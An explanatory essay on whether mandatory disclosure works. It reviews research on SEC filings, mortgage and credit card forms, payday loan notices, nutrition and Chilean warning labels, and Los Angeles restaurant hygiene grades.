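The lawyer William O. Douglas, who later led the SEC, predicted at the outset that ordinary investors would get little from balance sheets and contracts, because they lacked the training or only wanted a quick profit. Forty years later Sommer conceded that most individual investors rarely used the filings. The SEC's online database, EDGAR, has since made them free to download. Using its server logs, Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, found that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times right after it came out. Actual readership is higher, since investors can also get the report from the company or a commercial data service, but 28 requests is still tiny for a company with thousands of shareholders.

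In a share market, disclosure can protect investors who never read it, because the few who do can sell as well as refuse to buy. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a note in its accounts reveals a lawsuit that makes them worth $45. A fund that reads the note sells its shares, and may also borrow shares to sell now and buy back later at a lower price. Its selling pushes the price down towards $45. If it sells 50,000 shares at an average of $47.50, it makes or saves $125,000, more than enough to pay for an analyst's time. A retired teacher who buys 20 shares the following week pays about $45 without having heard of the lawsuit.

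Professional investors who read company reports act as intermediaries for other investors without publishing a judgement. A fund's reward for reading a report depends on how much it can trade, whereas the one person in 500 who reads a software licence can only decline to buy one copy. The fund's trades also correct the price for everyone else, whether or not it means to help them.

The arrangement fails if investors cannot profit from reading the reports. In a company worth $9 million whose shares hardly trade, a fund might be able to sell only $10,000 worth before the price drops. Even if the shares are overpriced by 10%, the fund makes at most $1,000, which is too little to justify a week spent on the accounts. Readers must also be able to trust the reports, so enforcement is still needed. And the arrangement cannot work for private companies, which have no public share price to correct.

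Even in a well-functioning market, the share price protects people only as investors. If a factory's pollution costs its town $50 million but the company will never have to pay, a perfectly informed investor has no financial reason to sell over it.

### Longer reports and missed changes

Annual reports have become harder for professionals to read too. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined reports filed from 1996 to 2013 and found that the median length had roughly doubled, to nearly 50,000 words. The reports also became less specific, more repetitive and harder to read, with more boilerplate and more text carried over from the year before. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standards body explained most of the growth. Nearly all of it came from three topics: fair-value accounting, internal controls and the risks facing the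 company.

Lawyers who mainly worry about lawsuits have good reason to use standard wording. A company that lists every conceivable risk is harder to accuse of hiding one, and wording that was accepted last year will probably be accepted again. Investors then have to find the information that matters among pages that could describe any competitor.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether investors notice changes in the text of company reports, by comparing each company's quarterly and annual reports with its earlier ones. Most companies changed little. Those that changed a lot tended to do worse afterwards, with lower profits and more bankruptcies. Buying the companies with the most stable text and betting against those with the most changed text would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual risk factors explain. That figure comes from the best of several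 versions of the strategy and doesn't subtract trading costs, so it probably overstates what a real fund could have made.

Share prices hardly reacted when the changed reports came out. They fell over the next few months, as the bad news became known in other ways. Investors had the most to gain from this information, but they missed it, although it was public and a computer could have found it by comparing two documents. Anyone who bought one of these shares in the meantime paid too much. Changes to the risk section were especially informative, even though that section is full of boilerplate.

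The duty to file also restrains managers directly. Sommer, who had been a securities lawyer, said that companies often dropped questionable deals with insiders because they would have had to report them. He also described a lawyer for the banks about to sell bonds for the Penn Central railroad, who could insist on full disclosure because the law required it. The sale was cancelled, and the railroad collapsed.

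### Reports of cyber incidents

In 2023 the SEC applied the same approach to cyber incidents. A listed company must now report an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company makes that decision itself, and must do so without unreasonable delay. Its annual report must also describe how it manages cyber risks and who oversees them.

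Some early reports covered incidents that the company had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each reported intrusions into their email systems under the new item, and both wrote that the effect had not been material so far. Reporting early was cautious and arguably helpful, but if every company did so, investors would struggle to pick out the serious cases. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to keep the new item for material incidents and to report others under a different heading.

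The SEC has also acted against vague wording. In October 2024 it penalised four companies for misleading statements about how they had been affected by a widespread attack that came through SolarWinds software. The technology company Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken its data. The statements predated the 2023 rule, so the SEC relied on the older duty not to mislead investors. Until the SEC investigated, only people inside Unisys could compare the description with the facts, so readers of its reports could not have known it was false.

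Companies' disclosure duties depend on who runs the SEC. In March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending its climate-risk disclosure rule in court, a year after adopting it. It had already put the rule on hold because of the legal challenge, so no company had ever had to report under it.

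## Loan and credit card disclosures

Shareholders who never read a company's accounts get some protection from professional investors, whose trades set the share price. Mortgage borrowers get much less help from other people's reading. Each borrower signs a separate loan, and a lender can charge one household more than another, so a borrower who reads carefully may get a better deal without improving anyone else's. Loan disclosures therefore depend heavily on each borrower understanding the form.

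The main American law on loan disclosure, the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, required lenders to describe loan terms on a common form and in consistent language (Atlanta Fed, *Know before You Owe*, 2016). The best-known figure it requires lenders to disclose is the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses interest and other finance charges as a yearly rate.

Without a common measure, a lender can make a loan look cheaper than it is. Suppose a lender advertises 6%, adds $6 to a $100 loan, and collects the $106 in twelve monthly instalments. The borrower owes the full $100 only during the first month and about half of it on average over the year, so the true yearly rate is nearly 11%. Fees also raise the true rate. If someone borrows $1,000 for a year at 10% and the lender deducts a $50 fee at the start, the borrower receives $950 and repays $1,100, which is an APR of 15.8%.

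The gap between the quoted price and the APR is widest for payday loans, which are small advances that borrowers repay on their next payday. A typical fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed. If the next payday is two weeks away, the APR is

(15 ÷ 100) × (365 ÷ 14) = 3.91, or about 390% a year.

A credit card with a 20% APR would charge about 77 cents on the same $100 over two weeks. A payday borrower would pay $390 in fees only by renewing the loan every two weeks for a year. But the APR, unlike the $15 fee, lets borrowers compare the two loans directly.

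### What borrowers understood from the mortgage forms

By the 2000s, American mortgage borrowers received a Truth in Lending statement and a "good faith estimate" of closing costs, the latter required by a 1974 law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brings cases against deceptive lenders, had seen that these forms did not prevent deception, but there was little research on whether borrowers understood them. Two FTC economists, Lacko and Pappalardo, studied this in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). They first interviewed 36 people in Maryland who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months. Most arrived happy with their loans, but some became less happy when they went through their own papers and found costs or penalties they had not known about. Even people who had spent considerable time comparing offers had overlooked such terms.

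The economists then tested 819 recent borrowers in 12 places across the country. About half had borrowed from subprime lenders, which mostly serve people with weak credit records. Each person received forms for two invented loans and could look at them while answering questions about the loans. Half used the existing forms, and half used a three-page form the economists had designed from scratch, with all the main costs on the first page. The table gives the share of each group who got a fact wrong or missed it.

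| Fact about the loan | Existing forms | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Interest rate | 32% | 20% |
| Large final payment | 30% | 30% |
| APR | 20% | 5% |

The existing forms caused some of these mistakes. The Truth in Lending statement gave an "amount financed", which many people took to be the amount of the loan. It was the loan minus the finance charges the borrower had paid in advance. Many also thought a "discount fee" was a discount they had received, when it was a fee they had paid. Four-fifths of those using the existing forms could find the APR, but about the same share did not know why it sometimes differed from the interest rate.

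People using the redesigned form answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for the existing forms. The gain was larger for complicated loans (22 percentage points) than for simple ones (16 points), and about equal for prime and subprime borrowers. The new form did not help people notice or understand a large final payment, which three in ten missed or misread with either form. On a sample of the new form, the borrower pays $1,254.95 a month for ten years and then owes $190,568 all at once.

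The test measured what people understood, not which loans they took out. The question closest to a real choice was which of two loans cost less. The error rate on that question fell by 13 percentage points, much less than for up-front charges. The results may also overstate how well either form works in practice, because nobody in the test faced a closing deadline, a pile of other papers or a dishonest broker. But people have more reason to concentrate when their own home is at stake.

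In a 2008 presentation, *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, the same economists said that ineffective forms had probably contributed to the mortgage crisis, though they did not call the forms its main cause. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it because it used only fixed-rate loans and did not track what people actually borrowed. The crisis also involved more complex adjustable-rate loans.

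### The combined forms in use since 2015

In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which merged the overlapping mortgage disclosures into two forms, the Loan Estimate and the Closing Disclosure. Lenders have had to use them for most mortgages since October 2015. The law that created the bureau also required it to assess each significant rule within five years, so there is some evidence from the actual market.

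*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Assessment of TRID Mortgage Loan Disclosure Rule* summarises the bureau's findings on the rule, which the industry calls TRID. The new forms made it easier for borrowers to find key facts, compare lenders' offers, and check the final costs against the initial estimate. The evidence on whether borrowers understood the forms better was mixed but leaned positive. Adapting to the rule cost lenders sizeable sums. Interest rates and the number of new loans either did not change or changed only briefly around the time the rule took effect.

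*Economic Consequences of Transparency Regulation*, a study of how banks responded to the rule, argues that banks should have to charge less if clearer forms help borrowers compare rates and fees. The bureau's assessment found no lasting fall in interest rates. It could still have missed a saving of a few hundred dollars for some borrowers, because mortgage rates move for many other reasons and a slow improvement would not show up around a single date. The bureau was judging its own rule, so its favourable findings warrant caution, but it had less reason to play down an effect on prices.

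### When disclosing brokers' pay misled borrowers

An accurate disclosure can also lead people to worse choices. Many American borrowers arranged mortgages through brokers, and lenders paid brokers a premium for loans at higher interest rates than the borrowers qualified for. For example, a lender might pay a broker $2,000 for a loan at 6.5% to someone who qualified for 6%. The broker could use the money to reduce the borrower's closing costs or could keep it. In 2002 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed requiring brokers to disclose the payment to borrowers. Lenders that dealt directly with the public could earn the same amount from the same loan but would not have had to disclose it.

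Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposal on about 500 recent mortgage customers, randomly divided into five groups. All the groups saw the costs of two hypothetical loans. Three groups also saw a disclosure of the broker's payment on one of the loans, with a different version for each group. The other two groups did not.

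When the broker's loan was cheaper, 85% and 94% of people in the groups without the disclosure chose it. In the groups that saw the disclosure, 60% to 70% did, and 16% to 27% chose the more expensive loan. When the two loans cost the same, about four-fifths of people without the disclosure said either would do. With the disclosure, 25% to 30% said so, and most of those who picked a loan picked the direct lender's. A version written by FTC staff did no better than the department's original.

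Borrowers could already see what they would pay from the interest rate and closing costs. Many people seem to have treated the broker's payment as an extra cost, which it was not, or as a reason to distrust the offer. Because only brokers had to disclose, direct lenders looked cheaper than they were. Conflict-of-interest disclosures by doctors and financial advisers also depend on the recipient knowing how to use the information.

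The experiment used short forms, which made people more likely to notice the disclosure, so the disclosure would probably mislead fewer borrowers in a real transaction. The economists also did not test a broker's loan that cost more than the direct lender's, where distrust of brokers would have led people to the right choice. The disclosure would probably have helped only a little in that case, because about 90% of people who did not see it could already identify the cheaper loan.

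### Fee limits and a repayment notice in one law

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act) included both disclosure requirements and direct regulation, so the two can be compared. From February 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the cardholder had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, they could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

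The disclosure, a notice on the monthly statement, had to show how long the debt would last if the cardholder paid only the minimum, what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months, and the total cost of each option. For example, someone who owes $1,000 at 16.5% interest and pays a fixed $20 a month will take 83 months to clear the debt and pay about $1,660 in total. Paying about $35 a month clears it in three years, for about $1,260.

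Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied both parts of the law with monthly records of 160 million accounts at the largest American card-issuing banks. They used difference-in-differences to compare consumer credit cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The two are similar in most other respects. Banks check the applicant's personal credit score for both and usually run both from the same department. Before the law, fees, interest charges and borrowing on the two had followed parallel trends.

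The fee limits had a large effect. Among cardholders with credit scores below 660, roughly the lowest 30%, total fees fell by 5.3 percentage points of the average balance, or about $58 per account a year. Among those with higher scores, they fell by 0.5 points, or about $8. Overall, fees fell by 1.6% of balances, which comes to $11.9 billion a year when applied to the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards in early 2010.

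Banks mostly kept processing purchases that took people over their limit, but stopped charging for them. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks made up for the lost fees by raising interest rates or lending less. However, their estimates were too imprecise to rule out that higher interest recovered up to 61% of the lost fees on accounts with low credit scores. Even if banks had recovered that share from all customers, cardholders would still have saved about $4.6 billion a year. The data cover less than two years after the limits took effect, so they do not show whether banks later found other ways to charge.

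The repayment notice had a much smaller effect. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Among accounts that owed more than $1,000, it rose by about 0.8 points. There was no evidence that overall repayments changed, but an effect this small would be too small to distinguish from ordinary seasonal movements. Some people who switched to the 36-month amount may previously have paid more.

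To estimate the most the notice could have saved, the researchers assumed that everyone who switched had previously paid nothing, which put the saving at about $24 a year per person. Only 0.4% of accounts switched, so the national total was at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of the saving from the fee limits. This calculation ignores how debt shrinks as repayments accumulate, so a lasting change of habit could have saved more. But even if everyone who switched had cleared their debt completely, the same arithmetic gives a saving of only about $1.5 billion a year.

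The notice could help only cardholders who opened the statement, saw the 36-month figure and found the extra money each month. The cap on late fees protected people who did none of this. Many people who banked online probably never saw the notice, because their bank put it only in a PDF of the full statement. A more prominent notice might have done better, but cardholders would still have had to take the other steps. The notice was inexpensive and didn't stop anyone from borrowing as they wished.

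### A message that changed borrowing

Payday lenders already had to state the APR on the loan papers, but many of their customers did not know it. Bertrand and Morse, economists at the University of Chicago, telephoned 185 borrowers in 2008. About half said they did not know the typical APR of a payday loan in their area. Many of those who answered gave a figure close to 15% or 17%, confusing the fee per $100 with a yearly rate. Most of those who answered a question about the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period.

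Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether a different message would change what people did. They worked with a national payday lender, which hands customers their cash in an envelope. At 77 stores in 11 states, they replaced the usual envelope on randomly chosen days with one that carried one of three messages:

- **APR:** a typical payday loan costs 443% a year, against 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage.
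- **Dollar cost:** borrowing $300 costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
- **Renewals:** a chart of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it back.

The lender then supplied its records on 1,441 customers who had agreed to take part, out of 6,538 who borrowed on those days. In the previous year these customers had taken an average of nine loans of about $370 each and paid about $534 in fees.

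Customers who received the regular envelope borrowed again in 54% of the pay periods that followed. The dollar-cost message reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%, over roughly four months. The other two messages reduced it by less, and in the main analysis those reductions could have been due to chance. The differences between the three messages were too small to show that one was better than another. Customers who saw no message borrowed an average of $235 per pay period. The average was $55 lower with the dollar-cost message, $38 lower with the APR message and $28 lower with the renewals chart. Some customers also received a planner for cutting small expenses, which had no effect on whether they borrowed.

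The dollar-cost message probably worked because borrowers didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. Otherwise, a customer who thinks of a payday loan as costing $45 has to remember that the fee recurs every two weeks and then add up the payments. The message also reached people as they received the cash, and it concerned a decision most of them would soon face again. The message had no clear effect on borrowers with a college degree.

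The lender's records do not show whether customers went to a competitor. The researchers found a similar effect in the few areas with no competing store, or only one or two, but these samples were small. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post on the study, notes that the experiment also held the lender's behaviour fixed. If a law required the same message, lenders might change their prices or train staff to explain it away.

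In January 2012, Texas began requiring payday lenders to give customers a notice modelled on the experiment, which compared the cost with other kinds of credit and showed how often borrowers renewed. *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2022) found that loan volume fell by 12% and stayed lower. The experiment found a similar reduction of 11%, but in repeat borrowing rather than loan volume. A 2021 version of the study reported no effect on prices, so there is little sign that lenders offset the fall in lending by changing what they charged.

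Austin and Dallas went further by limiting the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income and requiring borrowers to pay down the principal as they went. Loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas when the cities began enforcing the rules, not when the rules took effect. Some of the lost business may have moved to lenders outside the city limits.

A fall in lending does not show that borrowers were better off. Someone who can't get a payday loan may be unable to repair the car that takes them to work. Bertrand and Morse took no position on whether disclosure is enough to remedy payday borrowing, because the people who kept borrowing may have ignored the message or had good reasons to borrow. The notice left that choice to the customer, whereas the city limits also stopped some people who understood the cost and still wanted the loan.

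## Nutrition labels

American food companies could choose whether to print a nutrition label until 1994, when the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory on most foods. Even without the mandate, food came close to meeting the conditions for unraveling, in which all but the worst sellers disclose voluntarily, because labels were cheap and shoppers had good reason to believe them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing using labels and supermarket sales records from before and after the change.

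Unraveling had worked in part before the law. Every low-fat dressing carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so shoppers could infer that an unlabelled dressing was not low-fat. But the fat content of unlabelled dressings varied widely, and sales of the fattest fell significantly once the law forced their makers to disclose it.

Full unraveling would have left only the fattest dressings without a label. The cost of labelling could explain why a few makers left the label off, but hardly why most of the fattier dressings had none. Buyers' indifference to fat doesn't explain it either, because the fattest dressings lost sales. The most likely explanation is that many shoppers did not think badly enough of unlabelled bottles to make labelling worthwhile. The study covers only one product, though, and a general turn against fat in those years may have contributed to the fall in sales.

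### Calorie labels and what people eat

The best evidence on whether labels change eating comes from a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools health research. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 studies, 16 of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. It combines 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants to estimate the effect on what people choose. When the menu or packet shows calories, people who would otherwise pick a 600-calorie meal pick one with 11 fewer calories on average, a cut of 1.8%. The plausible range is 6 to 15 calories.

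Clarke and colleagues are confident in the result for ordering but much less sure of the result for eating. In eight studies with 2,134 participants, people ate 35 fewer calories, or 5.9% less, when they saw labels. Most of those studies were short laboratory experiments, and some reported their methods poorly. Labels may reduce eating more than ordering, because people may leave food on the plate after seeing the number, but an effect three times as large would be surprising, so the smaller figure for ordering is the safer guide.

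Studies of single chains have found larger effects. After New York City made chain restaurants post calories, Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen found that calories per transaction at Starbucks fell by 6%. In an experiment at Subway, customers randomly assigned to receive calorie information bought meals with about 8% fewer calories. Both teams warned that their settings were unusual and that the effects might be too small or too brief to change obesity rates.

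If the 11-calorie reduction held for three labelled meals a day, it would total 33 calories. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* cites a British government report, which estimated that eating 24 fewer calories a day would prevent the weight gain that most young adults in England experience over ten years. But few people eat three labelled meals a day. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review on calorie labelling and food choices*, the nutrition professor Tom Sanders doubted that such a small cut would affect weight at all, because the body compensates. He said that people normally lose weight only after a prolonged cut of well over 200 calories a day, and that shoppers tire of calorie labels on products they buy regularly.

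The review has other limitations. Eighteen of its studies involved mainly better-off people, and it includes only research from before August 2021. The evidence on alcoholic drinks was too limited to support a conclusion. The review also did not assess how the food industry responds to labels. Most experiments could not have shown this, since a restaurant has little reason to change its recipes for a trial of a few weeks. Keith Frayn, an Oxford specialist in metabolism, commented that the long-run effect is therefore probably larger, if anything, than the review's estimate.

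### How producers responded

*Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, by the US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, suggests that a mandatory label may at first affect manufacturers' decisions more than shoppers' choices. The evidence on the 1994 American label is not encouraging. The department's Economic Research Service could compare the years before and after the law only for processed meats and bacon, and their nutritional quality changed at the same pace in both periods.

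Moorman, Ferraro and Huber (2012), in *Unintended Nutrition Consequences*, used broader data, with two large samples spanning 30 product categories. They compared brands that had to carry the label with products the law did not cover. The labelled brands became less nutritious relative to the others, but their taste improved. One plausible reason is that a brand can no longer stand out by printing a label when all its rivals must print one too, while shoppers notice taste even if they never read the label.

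That label is a table of numbers on the back of the packet. Labels on the front that give a verdict, such as a colour or a warning, seem to do more to change recipes. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviews 26 articles on reformulation, meaning changes to the product itself. In the review, two studies of labels without a verdict found no effect. All but one of the articles on labels with a verdict reported some reformulation, most often a cut in sodium or sugar, though the amount varied. Some of these schemes were voluntary, so the companies that joined may have been the ones already planning healthier recipes.

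A plain number on a label can sometimes be enough to get manufacturers to change their products. From January 2006, American labels had to state the amount of trans fat, and manufacturers then substantially reduced it or removed it from packaged foods, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. Trans fat is a single ingredient that manufacturers can replace, so they had a clear target. They also faced other pressures, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change the label caused.

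A warning can also fail to change what companies sell. New York City made chain restaurants put a warning icon beside menu items high in sodium. About a year later, the chains offered as many high-sodium items as before, according to an evaluation cited in *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*.

### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require front-of-package warnings on packaged foods nationwide. A product must carry a separate "high in" label for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat. For solid foods, the first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019.

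*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of labelled cereals fell by an average of 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted until the data ended in 2018. This figure overstates the loss to labelled cereals, because a shopper who switches to an unlabelled cereal both lowers labelled sales and raises unlabelled sales.

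The effect depended on what shoppers already believed. In a survey in Argentina, where no such labels existed, 1,500 people estimated the sugar and calories in each cereal. They judged sugar fairly well, but their calorie estimates were only weakly related to the true figures. Labelled cereals that people had thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones, and the loss persisted. Sales of labelled cereals that people already thought high in calories also fell, but the drop faded after six months.

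Producers also changed their recipes. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, as were nine of the 27 above the sugar limit. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%, with each product weighted by its sales before the law.

*Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024), a later study of all food categories, found that sugar fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, or 9%, and calories fell from 488 to 457 per dollar, or 6%. Shoppers switching products and producers changing recipes both contributed. To separate the two effects, the study recalculated sugar per dollar as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe. Any fall in that figure came from switching, and the rest of the actual fall came from reformulation.

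Shoppers switched within categories, such as from one cereal to another, and hardly at all from one kind of food to another. Cereal made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law. Shoppers learned little from the labels on soft drinks, whose sugar content they already knew almost exactly, and the relative fall in soft drink sales was about 10%.

The labels took effect across Chile at once, so these studies have no unaffected group for comparison. Chile also restricted advertising of labelled foods to children and banned their sale in schools. Those rules covered every labelled product, so they do not easily explain why sales fell most for products that shoppers had been mistaken about. The studies measured purchases but not weight or health.

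### Why a producer changes the recipe

A producer may change a recipe for everyone to keep the minority of customers a warning label would drive away. Suppose a company sells a million boxes of a cereal a year at a profit of $1 a box. The cereal is just over the sugar limit, and a warning label would drive away 10% of its buyers, losing the company $100,000 a year. A new recipe that avoids the label costs 5 cents more a box, or $50,000 a year, so the company changes it. The 90% of buyers who would have ignored the label get less sugar too. If the label would drive away only 4% of buyers, the company would lose $40,000 by accepting it, so it would keep the old recipe.

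This is the informed-minority argument that failed for software licences, but the conditions are better here. A shopper can take in a warning on the front of a packet without reading anything else, and can compare the packet with the one beside it. The company can measure its lost sales, often estimate them in advance, and knows exactly what it must do to avoid the label.

Whether companies reformulate a product depends largely on the cost of a new recipe. Nearly all the Chilean yogurts above the sugar limit fell below it, but only 5% of the cookies did. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener that tastes similar. Sugar also gives cookies and cereals bulk, and they may crumble without it. Products closer to the limit were more likely to change, and Coca-Cola reformulated regular Fanta and Sprite in 2017 to remove their sugar warnings.

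Barahona and his co-authors used a model of the cereal market to estimate how much producers' responses added. The table gives the average gain per shopper, a dollar figure that combines health, taste and price.

| What producers can do in the simulation | Gain per shopper a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so only shoppers respond | $0.27 |
| Change prices | $0.25 |
| Change prices and recipes | $0.46 |

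The policy was worth 70% more with reformulation than with shoppers' switching alone, even though the new recipes cost more to make and raised prices. The estimate assumes producers kept the taste the same. The gain is only 1.8% of cereal spending. In the model, the labels gave shoppers 8% of the gain they would get from knowing the exact content of every cereal.

### Better recipes and better-looking numbers

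Reformulation is an improvement when the disclosed number measures the harm, or something close to it, and the producer lowers the number by changing the product. Much of the reformulation in Chile meets both conditions. A cereal with less sugar per 100 grams gives people less sugar per bowl. Because the limits apply to a fixed weight, a company cannot avoid a label by declaring a smaller serving. The researchers also found no evidence that companies changed package sizes.

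The fixed limit still distorts what companies do. A cereal with 23 grams of sugar per 100 grams can lose its warning by dropping to 22, which will hardly affect anyone's health. A cereal with 40 grams would keep its warning after a cut to 30, so its maker has little reason to make that larger cut. Of the nine Chilean cereals whose sugar fell enough to avoid a warning, six ended up between 20 and 22.5 grams. Of the 13 whose calories fell enough, eight ended up right at the limit.

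Shoppers can then draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. In interviews, Chilean consumers did not seem to realise that unlabelled products might be just below the limit. Formerly labelled cereals raised the average sugar content of the unlabelled group, so people who chose unlabelled cereals got more sugar than if no recipe had changed. In the simulation with new recipes, this more than cancelled the benefit from cutting sugar, and the overall gain came mainly from fewer calories. The 11.5% fall in average sugar does not reflect this problem, because it is calculated with shoppers' purchases fixed at their pattern before the law.

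Regulators can reduce the distortion by accounting for reformulation when they set the limit. In the model, the best limit would be 16.5 grams of sugar if recipes never changed. If producers can change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which gives shoppers a 20% larger gain. When Chile later tightened its limits, producers reformulated again. By 2021 many products were just under the new limits, but only in categories where reformulation was cheap. A sugar tax avoids the problem because it rewards producers for every gram they remove. In the simulations, the best tax cut sugar by 31% more than the best label, but shoppers gained less overall because they paid more for cereal.

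A change that lowers the disclosed nutrient by adding something the label does not count is harder to judge. When a producer replaces the sugar in yogurt with a sweetener, the effect on health also depends on the sweetener, which Chile's four warnings do not cover. American regulators face a similar problem with the "Nutrition Info" box that the Food and Drug Administration has proposed for the front of packages, partly to press companies to reformulate. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration*, a 2026 article, objects that the box measures healthfulness crudely, by added sugar, saturated fat and sodium alone. It points out that the body handles added and naturally occurring sugar in the same way. If so, a producer could improve the label by replacing added sugar with naturally occurring sugar, without improving anyone's diet.

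## Restaurant hygiene grades

A restaurant hygiene grade is simpler than a nutrition label. An official inspector assigns a single letter, which diners see at the door as they choose where to eat. For years the grades in Los Angeles County were the standard example of a disclosure rule that worked, even among people who thought most such rules fail.

Los Angeles County made restaurants display their inspection results after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens on three evenings in November 1997. The Board of Supervisors voted for the rule unanimously a month later, and it took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year without warning. They started from 100 points and deducted a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for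 a dirty toilet. Under the new rule they also issued a card for the window, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

The county's 88 cities could each decide whether to require restaurants to display the cards. Until a city did so, its restaurants received a card but did not have to display it. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in places that required display.

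Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where posting was compulsory, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Diners also seemed to notice the grade cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Under compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

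Higher scores might only mean more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie turned to hospital records. They compared admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles County and the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, using a form of difference-in-differences. As a further control, they used admissions for digestive illnesses that food poisoning does not cause, such as ulcers. In 1998 foodborne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Using their full model, they estimated that the grades reduced foodborne admissions by about 20%. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 of these admissions a year, so the reduction was roughly 60 to 90 a year.

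*Full Disclosure* made the Los Angeles grades its model of how to reach people when they are deciding. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho pointed out in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated restaurant grading as an exception to their case against mandates. By 2014 Ben-Shahar and Schneider had begun to doubt the "sensational" fall in illness. Meanwhile, nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, had adopted or were adopting grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

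### The salmonella outbreak

While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and his co-authors found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even the 20% fall they had expected to look for would be hard to detect. A single outbreak can substantially raise a year's total. In 2014, one linked to the poultry company Foster Farms put about 186 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of the state's usual annual total.

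To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26, covering 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of foodborne illness that California requires from doctors and laboratories, which include many more cases. Between 1995 and 1999, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions for salmonella.

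The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Northern counties saw no overall increase. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and health officials warned people about raw eggs. Infections then fell across Southern California for the rest of the decade, so Los Angeles would have improved relative to the rest of the state even without grades.

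Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, shows this most plainly. The table gives reported salmonella infections per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

From 1997 to 1999 the rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County.

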